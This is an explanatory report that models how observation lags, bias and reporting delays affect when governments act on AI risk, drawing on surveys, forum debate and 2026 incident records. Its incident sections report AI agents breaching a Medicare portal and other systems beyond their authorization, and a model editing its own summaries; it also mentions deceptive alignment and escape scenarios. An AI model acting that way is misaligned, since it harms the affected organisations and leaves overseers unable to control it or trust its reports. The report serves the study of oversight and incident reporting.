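# Modeling how late and how accurately decision-makers perceive AI risk

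## Actual AI risk, perceived AI risk and the response to it

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate how likely AI systems are to cause harm on a very large scale, and how soon. The harm might come from a pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help, or from a system that escapes human control. Some forecasts model only how the danger grows as systems become more capable, and leave out any human response. In others, governments and AI companies respond to the growing danger by testing more, releasing less, slowing down or stopping, which lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe.

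How much a reaction lowers the risk depends on when it comes. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* recounts an optimistic argument from Google's chief executive. The page is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superhuman AI. By its account, he called the underlying risk of humanity being wiped out "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. The writers object that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry regularly expect regulation to fix the problem. This is testimony from committed opponents, not a survey, but it points to a gap in the optimistic argument, because people rally in response to the risk they perceive, not the actual risk.

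Modeling how late and how accurately decision-makers perceive AI risk requires two variables. *Actual risk* is the danger that a model assigns to the world at a given time, whether or not anyone in the model knows it. *Perceived risk* is the decision-maker's estimate of the actual risk at that time. A forecaster who uses a single variable for both assumes, usually without saying so, that the decision-maker knows the actual risk exactly and immediately.

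Actual risk and perceived risk affect each other. When actual risk rises, part of the rise produces evidence, such as incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, short of catastrophe), worrying test results and warnings from researchers. Some of this evidence reaches decision-makers, who revise their estimate of the risk. They act once the estimate reaches a threshold, and if their response works, it lowers the actual risk or slows its growth. This changes the evidence they see the next month. Engineers call this negative feedback, and a thermostat works the same way. If its thermometer is in the wrong room, it still switches the heating on and off, but at the wrong times. With AI, companies also decide what to disclose and deploy, so there can be little evidence even when the danger is high. This is one argument against waiting for evidence before acting.

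### From monthly hazard to probability

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. To get from monthly hazards to a probability over a longer period, it is easiest to start with the chance of getting through. If the hazards in successive months are h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, the world survives all n months with probability

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

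For small h, 1 − h is almost exactly exp(−h), and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The product is therefore close to exp(−H), where H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ is the cumulative hazard. The probability that a catastrophe has happened by the end is what remains:

P = 1 − exp(−H).

When H is small, P and H are nearly equal. For example, an H of 0.01 gives a P of 0.995 percent. As H grows, P falls further below it, because a catastrophe can happen only once while H keeps adding up. An H of 0.5 gives a P of 39 percent, and an H of 1 gives 63 percent.

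If the hazard starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, where D is the doubling time, then at month t it equals h₀ × 2^(t/D). Adding it up continuously gives

H(t) = h₀ × (D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1).

The following example is also the baseline for the models of perception that come after it. The monthly hazard starts at 0.01 percent and doubles every six months. Decision-makers act when perceived risk, measured as a monthly hazard, reaches 0.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from data. The example is meant to show how a change in perception changes a result when everything else stays fixed.

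Without any action, the example runs as follows.

| Month | Monthly hazard | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | 0.04% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 24 | 0.16% | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 36 | 0.64% | 0.055 | 5.3% |
| 48 | 2.6% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 60 | 10% | 0.89 | 59% |

With perfect perception, perceived risk equals actual risk in every month, and the decision-makers act when the hazard has grown tenfold. That takes about 3.32 doublings of six months each, or about 20 months. The cumulative hazard by then is 0.0001 × 8.66 × 9, or about 0.0078, so the probability that a catastrophe has already happened is about 0.8 percent.

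The 0.8 percent covers only the risk before decision-makers act. The risk afterwards depends on how well and how quickly their action works. If it removed the hazard completely and immediately, the total risk would be 0.8 percent, compared with 59 percent over five years if nobody acted. The five-year forecast therefore depends mostly on the response. Delay also adds a lot of risk because the hazard keeps doubling. More than half of the 0.8 percent comes from the last six of the 20 months before they act.

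### Lag, noise and bias

Decision-makers can perceive a risk late. The observation lag is the time between an event or a change in risk and the decision-maker learning of it. It includes the reporting delay, which is the time news of an incident takes to arrive. The response lag is the time between perceiving a risk and a measure taking effect. It covers drafting, passing and enforcing a law or, inside a company, deciding to halt a training run and halting it. In the simplest model the two lags add up, so a year of either does the same damage. They should still be separate parameters, because faster incident reporting shortens the observation lag without speeding up legislation, and because a researcher would look for data on them in different records.

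Perception can also be wrong. Noise is variation in the evidence that does not come from changes in the actual risk, such as a quarter with few incidents by chance, a cluster of unrelated accidents, or a test that happened to go well. It pushes the estimate up in some months and down in others, and a decision-maker who collects enough independent evidence can average much of it away. Averaging does not remove systematic bias. For example, if companies report only half of what goes wrong, collecting more of their reports does not correct the undercount.

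Decision-makers can underestimate or overestimate the hazard. In the example, those who always perceive half the actual hazard reach their threshold when the actual hazard is 0.2 percent. They act at about 26 months, one doubling of the hazard late, and the probability of catastrophe by then is about 1.6 percent. Those who always perceive twice the actual hazard act at about 14 months, when that probability is about 0.3 percent. Overestimating looks better here only because the example ignores the downsides of acting. Restrictions can come too early or address the wrong danger, and a model that leaves out those downsides will always make exaggeration look better.

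A constant bias of one half therefore delays action by exactly as much as a six-month observation lag, so an outsider who saw only the date of action could not tell which had caused the delay.

### Expert judgment in place of actual risk

In the example, the actual hazard at month 12 is 0.04 percent because the specification sets it to that value. Nobody can calculate the real-world hazard from past frequency, because the catastrophe has never happened, so anyone who wants a figure has to ask people what they believe.

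*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It covered 24 types of AI risk and included 272 experts from 37 countries, over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization.

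The experts estimated probabilities under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risk. In this scenario, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent (95 percent interval 16.9 to 26.4), and 18 of the 24 risks had a mean probability of 10 percent or more. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by the same organizations and governments, the probability for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent. This cuts the cumulative hazard by nearly half and gives a rough expert guess at how much the action step of the loop achieves. The guess is rough because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have had different policies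 in mind.

The figure of 21.5 percent is not suitable as the actual risk in a model because, according to the study's own notes, its figures summarize what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk without a track record as forecasters, and in earlier research such specialists often put higher probabilities on extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues. The interval around the mean shows only how precisely the survey estimates the panel's average, and the experts disagreed most sharply about this end of the scale. The form of the question also mattered. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns from the full list, but twentieth by severity, which only those with relevant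 knowledge had rated.

A five-year probability from such a survey also does not determine how the hazard changes over time. A constant hazard of 0.40 percent a month gives 21.5 percent over 60 months, and so does a hazard that starts at 0.0027 percent a month and doubles every six months. With a threshold of 0.1 percent a month, perfectly informed decision-makers would act immediately in the first case but only after about 31 months in the second.

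In the loop, the Delphi figures count as perceived risk. They record what people who study the subject believe, and decision-makers may or may not consult those people. The figures were also published late. The last round closed in November 2025 and the report is dated June 2026, so an official who relied on the published version was reading beliefs that were already about seven months old, longer than one doubling time in the example.

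### Will society notice in time?

The best-known argument that perceived AI risk will keep up with actual risk is Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), published on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Barnett disputes what he calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the premise in many stories about AI catastrophe that the wider world will pay little attention to the danger. In one such story, by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-assisted virus kills about a thousand people and the public forgets it within days. Stefan Schubert had named the general tendency to make this assumption "sleepwalk bias" in 2016.

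Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Congress held hearings, and prominent scientists signed a warning about extinction, all while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He expected capabilities to grow continuously and visibly over years, so that people would see failures in weaker systems, study them, and tighten the rules as they went. In the LessWrong version of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he gave a 60 to 90 percent probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

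Barnett told a critic in the comments that his claim was about the trajectory, meaning how well society responds at a given time, given the evidence and capabilities at that time. He was not praising the policies of 2023. This is a claim about the loop, and it requires that evidence grow along with the actual risk, that the two lags together be short compared with the doubling time, and that no large downward bias persist. It does not require perfect perception. Barnett also did not expect errors in only one direction, and he worried more about hasty rules based on inaccurate risk models than about indifference.

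Several commenters agreed and went further. Under Barnett's post, JWS complained that many projections of AI doom have no way to incorporate "a negative societal feedback loop". He thought this omission should be stated prominently in two well-known forecasting models, Bio Anchors and A Compute Centric Framework. Another commenter, SammyDMartin, argued that governments had done nothing because they did not understand evidence that seemed obvious to specialists, and that observers had mistaken this for an inability to act. Now that governments understood the evidence, he argued, they would act, though not necessarily well. He pointed to Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which planned tests for deceptive behavior before anyone had caught a model in deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. If he was right, perceived risk can rise without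 an incident.

The objections concern different parts of the loop. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there is no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, no event after which everybody knows that everybody knows it is time to act. Whether a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe, could serve as one is disputed separately. He also expected the final rise in capability to take weeks or hours. A commenter on the LessWrong version similarly argued that regulation could keep pace with gradual progress and still fail in a fast takeoff, once AI systems improve themselves without human help. In the model, the effect of a delay depends on the ratio of the total lag to the doubling time, D. A six-month lag doubles the hazard at the moment of action if D is six months, but multiplies it by 64 if D is one month.

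Others doubted the evidence itself. One commenter thought that the tools to catch the most worrying forms of deception did not exist, so a good test result might mean little. This would bias perceived risk downward, especially for the systems that matter most. Another relayed an observation that participants at the British summit hardly discussed AI agents, perhaps because agents were still mediocre, much as regulators could not picture what GPT-3 implied until ChatGPT appeared. Decision-makers of this sort judge risk by the products they can already see, so their estimate trails the actual risk even when every report is prompt and accurate.

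The top reply in the LessWrong thread argued that people worried about AI had worked hard to bring about the policies of 2023. A second commenter pointed to China, which regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 with much less influence from that community, and to the European Union's AI Act, whose drafting began before catastrophic risk was a mainstream concern. He conceded that key parts of Biden's order did look like the community's work. Both may be right, since governments can want to regulate AI without focusing on catastrophic risk. For a modeler, the exchange means that how quickly and accurately a society perceives risk depends partly on whether people keep bringing the evidence to officials. A parameter fitted to a period of intense advocacy may therefore not hold afterward.

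Some of the disagreement concerns the response lag and the strength of the action, and would remain even if every decision-maker perceived the risk perfectly. Harrison Durland, replying to Barnett, feared that governments would delay or dilute their measures, or aim them at lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. On LessWrong, a skeptic recalled that tobacco and asbestos companies had held off effective regulation for decades. Another commenter, who thought alignment very hard, said that little short of a complete stop would reduce his alarm. A response can also be undone, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after its signing.

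## How long evidence of danger takes to reach decision-makers

An incident changes what decision-makers believe only after someone notices it, traces it to an AI system and tells a government, and officials judge it serious. Each step takes time, and the process can stop at any of them. In 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The case is unusually well documented because parliament later received almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages about it. The dates below come mainly from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

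### The path of one incident

During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, without anyone noticing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that an investigation would examine why the government's systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed earlier activity for other victims, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August.

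OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses to collect security tips from the public. This was consistent with OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, under which the company prefers to contact the recipient's security mailbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, conceded that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

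| Step | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has the incident on record | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 92 |
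| Prime minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

The widely reported figure of 84 days between the breach and the email counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days.

The observation lag therefore depends on whom the modeler treats as the decision-maker. Services Australia took the portal offline before any minister knew about the breach, so the lag was less than 88 days for the people who could repair the immediate problem, but longer for those who might change AI policy. On 19 September an aide to Gallagher asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies such risks. The agency's security chief answered that it had not, because it had first focused on verification and repair. OpenAI had named an AI model as the cause in its email, yet for nine days officials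 passed on the news as an ordinary security weakness.

Officials also have to judge how serious an incident is. Services Australia rated this one "low" impact, and a briefing of 18 September told the minister that it had no regulatory implications. Within a week, Albanese had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and ordered a review. Some of the information had also changed. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI later said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, according to IT-Online. A report can leave perceived risk almost unchanged until someone more senior reads it or a fuller version follows.

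### The rate at which reports arrive

To describe this process for many incidents at once, let λ(t) be the number of incidents that happen in month t. The detection probability, p, is the share of incidents that people notice, attribute to AI and report to the decision-maker. Of the incidents that do get reported, let f(s) be the share whose reports arrive s months after the event, so that all the values of f(s) add up to 1. The expected number of reports in month t is then

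r(t) = p × [f(0) × λ(t) + f(1) × λ(t − 1) + f(2) × λ(t − 2) + …].

Suppose 8 incidents happen in April, 12 in June and 15 in July. Half of all incidents get reported, and half of those reports take one month to reach decision-makers while the other half take three. The reports that arrive in July are then about incidents in June and April, and their expected number is 0.5 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8) = 5, compared with the 15 incidents that happen that month. Part of this gap is permanent, because half the incidents never reach decision-makers. The rest arises because the reports describe earlier months, when there were fewer incidents.

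The detection probability p is the product of the chances that people notice an incident, trace it to an AI system, and report it. If each chance is 80 percent, p is only 51 percent. It rises when more parties can report. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw lessons for AI from nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They call the range of parties from whom a system collects reports its coverage. Their example of high coverage is pesticides. Farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories, and state and federal agencies all contribute information, because the harm can turn up far from the company that made the product. Coverage for AI is lower. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that the independent incident databases often lack the detail needed to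 learn from a case.

If a developer catches 40 percent of incidents and outsiders, as a second channel, independently catch 30 percent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent and catch 58 percent. In practice the gain is probably smaller, since an incident that is hard for the developer to spot may be hard for everyone, and in the Medicare case the second channel contributed nothing.

That case also shows why p and f(s) may not stay constant. A single review in August found activity from June at four Australian public bodies. The resulting reports came from a more thorough search, so a modeler who read them as a sudden rise in incidents would overestimate how much the danger had grown. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. One of six cases that OpenAI published in September covered 27 instances in which a model had edited its own summaries, according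 to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI warned that the six reports did not indicate how often such behavior occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

### The effect of a fixed lag

In the simplest case every piece of evidence takes the same time, L, to arrive, and nothing else is wrong with it. At month t, decision-makers perceive the hazard as it stood at month t − L. With the starting hazard h₀ and doubling time D from before, perceived risk is

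h₀ × 2^((t − L)/D).

They act when this reaches their threshold, θ. The actual hazard at that moment is h₀ × 2^(t/D), which is larger than perceived risk by a factor of 2^(L/D). The actual hazard when they act is therefore

θ × 2^(L/D).

Putting this into the formula for the cumulative hazard gives

H = (D / ln 2) × (θ × 2^(L/D) − h₀).

In the running example, the hazard doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a 12-month lag. Decision-makers who intend to act when the hazard reaches 0.1 percent a month do not act until it reaches 0.4 percent, at about month 32 instead of month 20. By then, the probability that a catastrophe has already happened is 3.3 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

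| Observation lag | Actual monthly hazard when they act | Probability of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.10% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| 6 months | 0.20% | 1.6% |
| 12 months | 0.40% | 3.3% |
| 18 months | 0.80% | 6.6% |
| 24 months | 1.60% | 12.9% |

The Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, which corresponds to the three-month row.

Real reporting delays vary, and the average delay alone does not determine how far decision-makers underestimate the hazard. Suppose that the hazard and the number of incidents both double every six months, and that decision-makers judge the hazard from the number of reports they receive each month. If every report takes six months, they receive half as many as they would without delay. If half the reports arrive at once and half after 12 months, the average delay is still six months, but they receive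 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent as many. They would receive the same number if every report took about four months. When incidents are growing, fast reports add more to the monthly count than slow ones, so making a small share of reports very prompt can help more than modestly speeding up all of them.

Decision-makers who know both the lag L and the doubling time D can correct for the delay by multiplying the hazard they see by 2^(L/D), and so act on time. The fixed-lag model assumes that they instead treat old evidence as current. The correction works only while growth is steady. If the doubling time suddenly falls from six months to three, evidence of the change takes L months to arrive, and until then decision-makers apply the wrong factor.

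### Lags in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents long after they happened. OpenAI published its six cases on 16 September, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives dates for two of them. The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the press coverage of it. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic case in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

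| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file during a test | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | about 11 months |
| Cooperating OpenAI agents upload files | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | about 5 months |
| Anthropic's test breaches | from April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's test breach | May 2026 | September 2026 | about 4 months |
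| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 97 days |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 3 to 5 days |

The Hugging Face attack is the exception because the victim noticed and announced it. Even then, OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, four days after the public learned of it. The Indian Express adds that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks that its agents had filled a German wiki with content before the company confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

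The table gives the time to publication, but governments may learn of an incident earlier or later than that. Australian officials knew about the Medicare breach two weeks before the public did, while governments may have first learned of the two OpenAI uploads when they were published. The cases also differ greatly in severity. A model uploading a file so that it can cite it is much weaker evidence of danger than a break-in at a government agency, but an average over the table would give the two equal weight.

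Part of the delay comes from how companies publish. According to ITPro, OpenAI acknowledged that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or include them in a new model's documentation. If incidents occur evenly over time and a company publishes them every six months, batching alone adds three months to the average lag. Slow detection may add to the delay. OpenAI said it had observed its six cases in the previous six months, but The Indian Express dates one of them to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that case.

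According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the new framework aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including incidents that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times reports that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen into this group. The Medicare breach was missing from the September reports although OpenAI had emailed the Australian agency six days earlier, and Tom's Hardware says the slower track for complex cases is the likely reason. So publication delays are least predictable for the incidents most relevant to a government's view of the risk, even if nothing is deliberately withheld.

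### Incidents that nobody has reported yet

A list of known incidents makes delays look shorter than they are. A list compiled in December can include an incident from June only if the incident became known within six months. A June incident that takes two years to become known is missing from the list, so its long delay isn't counted. Statisticians call this right truncation.

The distortion is worse when incidents are becoming more frequent, because recent incidents then make up most of the total and only their quick reports have had time to arrive. Suppose half of all reports take two months and half take 14, so the true average delay is eight months. On any given date, the slow reports received cover incidents only up to 12 months earlier than the quick ones do. If the number of incidents doubles every six months, it doubles twice in that time, so the list contains four quick reports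 for every slow one. Its average delay is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.4 months, just over half the true average.

Epidemiologists met this problem in the 1980s when they studied AIDS among people infected by blood transfusions. A patient entered the data only after falling ill, so recent infections appeared only when the incubation period had been short. The correction compares each delay with the delays that could have appeared in the data. If an incident happened at time tᵢ and the list closes at time T, the longest visible delay is T − tᵢ. Writing F(s) for the share of reports that arrive within s months, the probability of seeing a delay sᵢ, given that the incident is in the list at all, is

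f(sᵢ) / F(T − tᵢ).

The analyst chooses the delay distribution that makes the whole set of observed delays most probable. A recent incident with a short delay is then weak evidence that delays are short, because recent incidents with long delays would not be in the data yet.

Analysts can use the same distribution of delays to estimate how many incidents are not yet known. Epidemiologists call this method nowcasting and used it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate current case numbers from incomplete reports. Suppose that 40 percent of the incidents that will ever become known are known within three months. If officials know of six incidents from three months ago, the eventual number is about 6 / 0.4 = 15. The estimate for the latest weeks is the least certain because the analyst divides a small count by a small share.

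For AI incidents in 2026, the correction would rest on six rows. That is far too few to estimate a distribution, and several come from the same company's reviews, so they are not independent. The method assumes that the delay distribution stays stable, but one review in August changed how quickly OpenAI found old incidents. It cannot recover delays longer than the period the data cover, and it leaves out incidents that nobody will ever report, which only a separate estimate of p can address. Journalists may also write about a case precisely because a company kept quiet for months, which would bias the table toward long delays. On balance, truncation is still a good reason to treat the lags in the table as too short, but nobody can say by how much.

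### Reporting deadlines

Laws that require companies to report incidents could shorten the lag. Wei and Heim found that, by November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. New York has since finalized its own law. The European and American rules set the following limits.

| Rule | Who must report | Time limit |
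|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, after a serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches |
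| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, after a safety incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |

Not all of these reporting deadlines apply yet. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers those systems, so its 15-day deadline will have little practical effect before then.

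OpenAI sent its email 29 days after it internally recorded the Medicare breach, about twice the 15-day limit and nearly ten times the 72-hour one. But all of these limits run from when the company learns of the incident, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of it. If the company had met a 72-hour limit, the Australian government would have heard 26 days earlier. In the running example, removing 26 days of lag lowers the hazard at the moment of action by about 9 percent. Immediate detection would have saved up to 54 days and lowered the hazard by up to about 19 percent. A reporting deadline doesn't shorten this longer detection stage unless companies must also monitor their systems closely enough to notice incidents.

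The scope of the laws matters as much as their deadlines. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and nobody has reported any injury from the Medicare breach. The Next Web points out that the German wiki incident does not clearly fit the European code's categories either, since they cover security breaches and serious harm. Near misses could be the most useful early evidence, but they are therefore the most likely to fall outside the law. The reports also go to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, and none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

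Many governments would have to rely on such indirect routes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment would miss any arrangements that officials keep confidential.

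### When reports arrive faster than officials can assess them

Better reporting brings more reports, and a supervisor with a fixed staff may fall behind. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates this problem with a supervisory body that receives reports from three sources. The monthly numbers are random and average 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organized crowdsourcing and 5 from experts. Each report has a value for the effort needed to examine it, a score for potential damage, and an accessibility score between 0 and 1 that measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. Most problems would do minor damage, but a few would do enormous damage. Expert reports tend to take more effort to examine and to concern greater damage. Under the chosen settings, they make up about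 12 percent of the reports but more than a third of the work.

Each simulation covers 15 months. During the first three, the body observes how much work comes in, and its monthly capacity is then half the average monthly workload from that period. Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies, with 100 simulations of each. Under the first three policies, the body handles reports in order of arrival, at random, or by priority, where a report's priority is ln(1 + accessibility × damage). The fourth, a diversity policy, also weighs priority but favors reports that widen the range of risk types covered.

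| Policy | Mean potential damage of handled reports | Mean cost of handled reports |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 |
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 |

The damage figures have no real-world unit, but their ratio is informative. Choosing by priority roughly tripled the average potential damage of the reports that the body got to. It also reduced attention to problems that ordinary users report, such as a confusing product or poor content moderation. The priority policy selects severe reports almost by construction, since damage is part of the score. The size of the gain depends on the assumed distributions, which Cebrian and colleagues chose to resemble earlier findings only qualitatively.

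The method also produced a similar pattern when applied to about 152,000 ChatGPT conversations that researchers had flagged as toxic. A toxicity classifier supplied both the cost and the damage values. The exercise shows that the sorting works on real text but does not test whether a regulator using it would prevent more harm.

In a further version of the model, a source reports more when the body handles a larger share of its reports than the source expects, and less when the body handles a smaller share. Expert reporting grew over time, while reporting by users and crowdsourcing projects declined. Risks that the body dealt with, such as security weaknesses, became rarer, and neglected ones returned. In the reporting equation, the detection probability for user-reported problems falls just as those problems return, so officials who counted reports would see an apparent improvement.

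The capacity assumption also affects the observation lag. If a body handles only half of its incoming work and takes reports in order of arrival, its backlog grows by half a month's incoming work every month. A report that arrives in month 10 waits until about month 20, and one that arrives in month 20 waits until about month 40. The lag therefore grows by a month every month instead of staying fixed.

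In the running example, officials who judge the hazard from the reports they are currently reading always see it as it stood at half the elapsed time. Their estimate reaches the threshold of 0.1 percent at about month 40, when the actual hazard is 1 percent a month and the probability that a catastrophe has already happened is 8.2 percent. This result is considerably worse than with a fixed lag of 12 months, and it assumes that the number of reports stays constant. Cebrian and colleagues report that monthly incidents and hazards in the OECD's incident monitor rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023. Some of that growth may reflect closer attention to AI, but a supervisor would have to deal with the reports either way.

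Sorting by priority keeps the wait short for the most important reports, as long as someone recognizes them on arrival. Services Australia's staff had already confirmed the Medicare breach when they rated it low-impact, and a supervisor sorting by that rating would have put it near the back of the queue.

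## Perceived risk as a quantity that adjusts gradually

Officials may read a report the day it arrives and still change their minds slowly. One alarming incident raises their estimate of the risk a little, and they wait for the next report before raising it again. System dynamics, a method for modeling how quantities build up and feed back on each other, treats perceived risk as a stock, which is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bathtub. The rate at which decision-makers revise their estimate is called the flow.

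John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) distinguishes material delays from information delays. Reports on their way to an official involve a material delay, because each one has to arrive. A belief changes with an information delay, which depends on how quickly people are willing to revise the belief rather than on anything arriving.

Let E be the monthly hazard that the current evidence indicates, and R the perceived risk. The basic equation is

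dR/dt = (E − R) / τ,

where τ is the time constant, the average time over which perception catches up with a change. If the evidence indicates 0.5 percent, decision-makers perceive 0.2 percent and τ is 12 months, then perceived risk rises at 0.3 / 12 = 0.025 percentage points a month. The rise slows as the gap closes. After a sudden and lasting change in the evidence, perceived risk covers 63 percent of the distance in one time constant and 95 percent in three.

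The same equation describes an average of all past evidence in which older evidence counts for less. Evidence from s months ago gets a weight proportional to exp(−s/τ), and the weighted average age of the evidence is τ. Each month, decision-makers close a fixed share of the gap between their estimate and the latest evidence. This share is the gain, K, and a time constant τ of 12 months corresponds to a gain of about 8 percent. Slow revision keeps a single odd month from swinging the estimate, and the best gain depends on how noisy the evidence is.

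### How far perception trails a growing hazard

Suppose the evidence shows the actual hazard exactly and without delay, so that only perception is slow. The hazard grows at a constant rate g, which equals ln 2 / D, or about 11.6 percent a month for a doubling time of six months. After a while perceived risk grows at the same rate and stays at a fixed fraction of the hazard. To find that fraction, write R = f × E. Since R grows at rate g, the left side of the equation is g × f × E. The right side is (E − f × E) / τ. Dividing both by E and solving for f gives

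f = 1 / (1 + gτ).

If the actual hazard doubles every six months and perception adjusts with a time constant of 12 months, gτ is 1.39, so decision-makers perceive 1 / 2.39, or 42 percent, of the actual hazard. When their estimate reaches the threshold of 0.1 percent, the actual hazard is 0.24 percent. This assumes that the perceived hazard starts at 42 percent of the actual hazard. If it starts at zero or at the actual hazard instead, the date of action moves by less than two days.

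Sterman calls this a first-order delay because it has one stage. Institutions often have several. A security team forms a view from incident reports, a ministry forms a view from the team's briefings, and a cabinet forms its own from the ministry's. An nth-order delay divides the total τ into n equal stages, each smoothing the output of the one before. Each stage lowers the estimate by a factor of 1 + gτ/n, so perceived risk settles at the actual hazard divided by

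(1 + gτ/n)ⁿ.

As n grows, this approaches exp(gτ) = 2^(τ/D), the factor for a fixed lag. First-order and fixed delays are therefore the two extremes of one family. In the running example, an average delay of 12 months has the following effects.

| How perception adjusts | Month of action | Actual monthly hazard when they act | Probability of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 20 | 0.10% | 0.8% |
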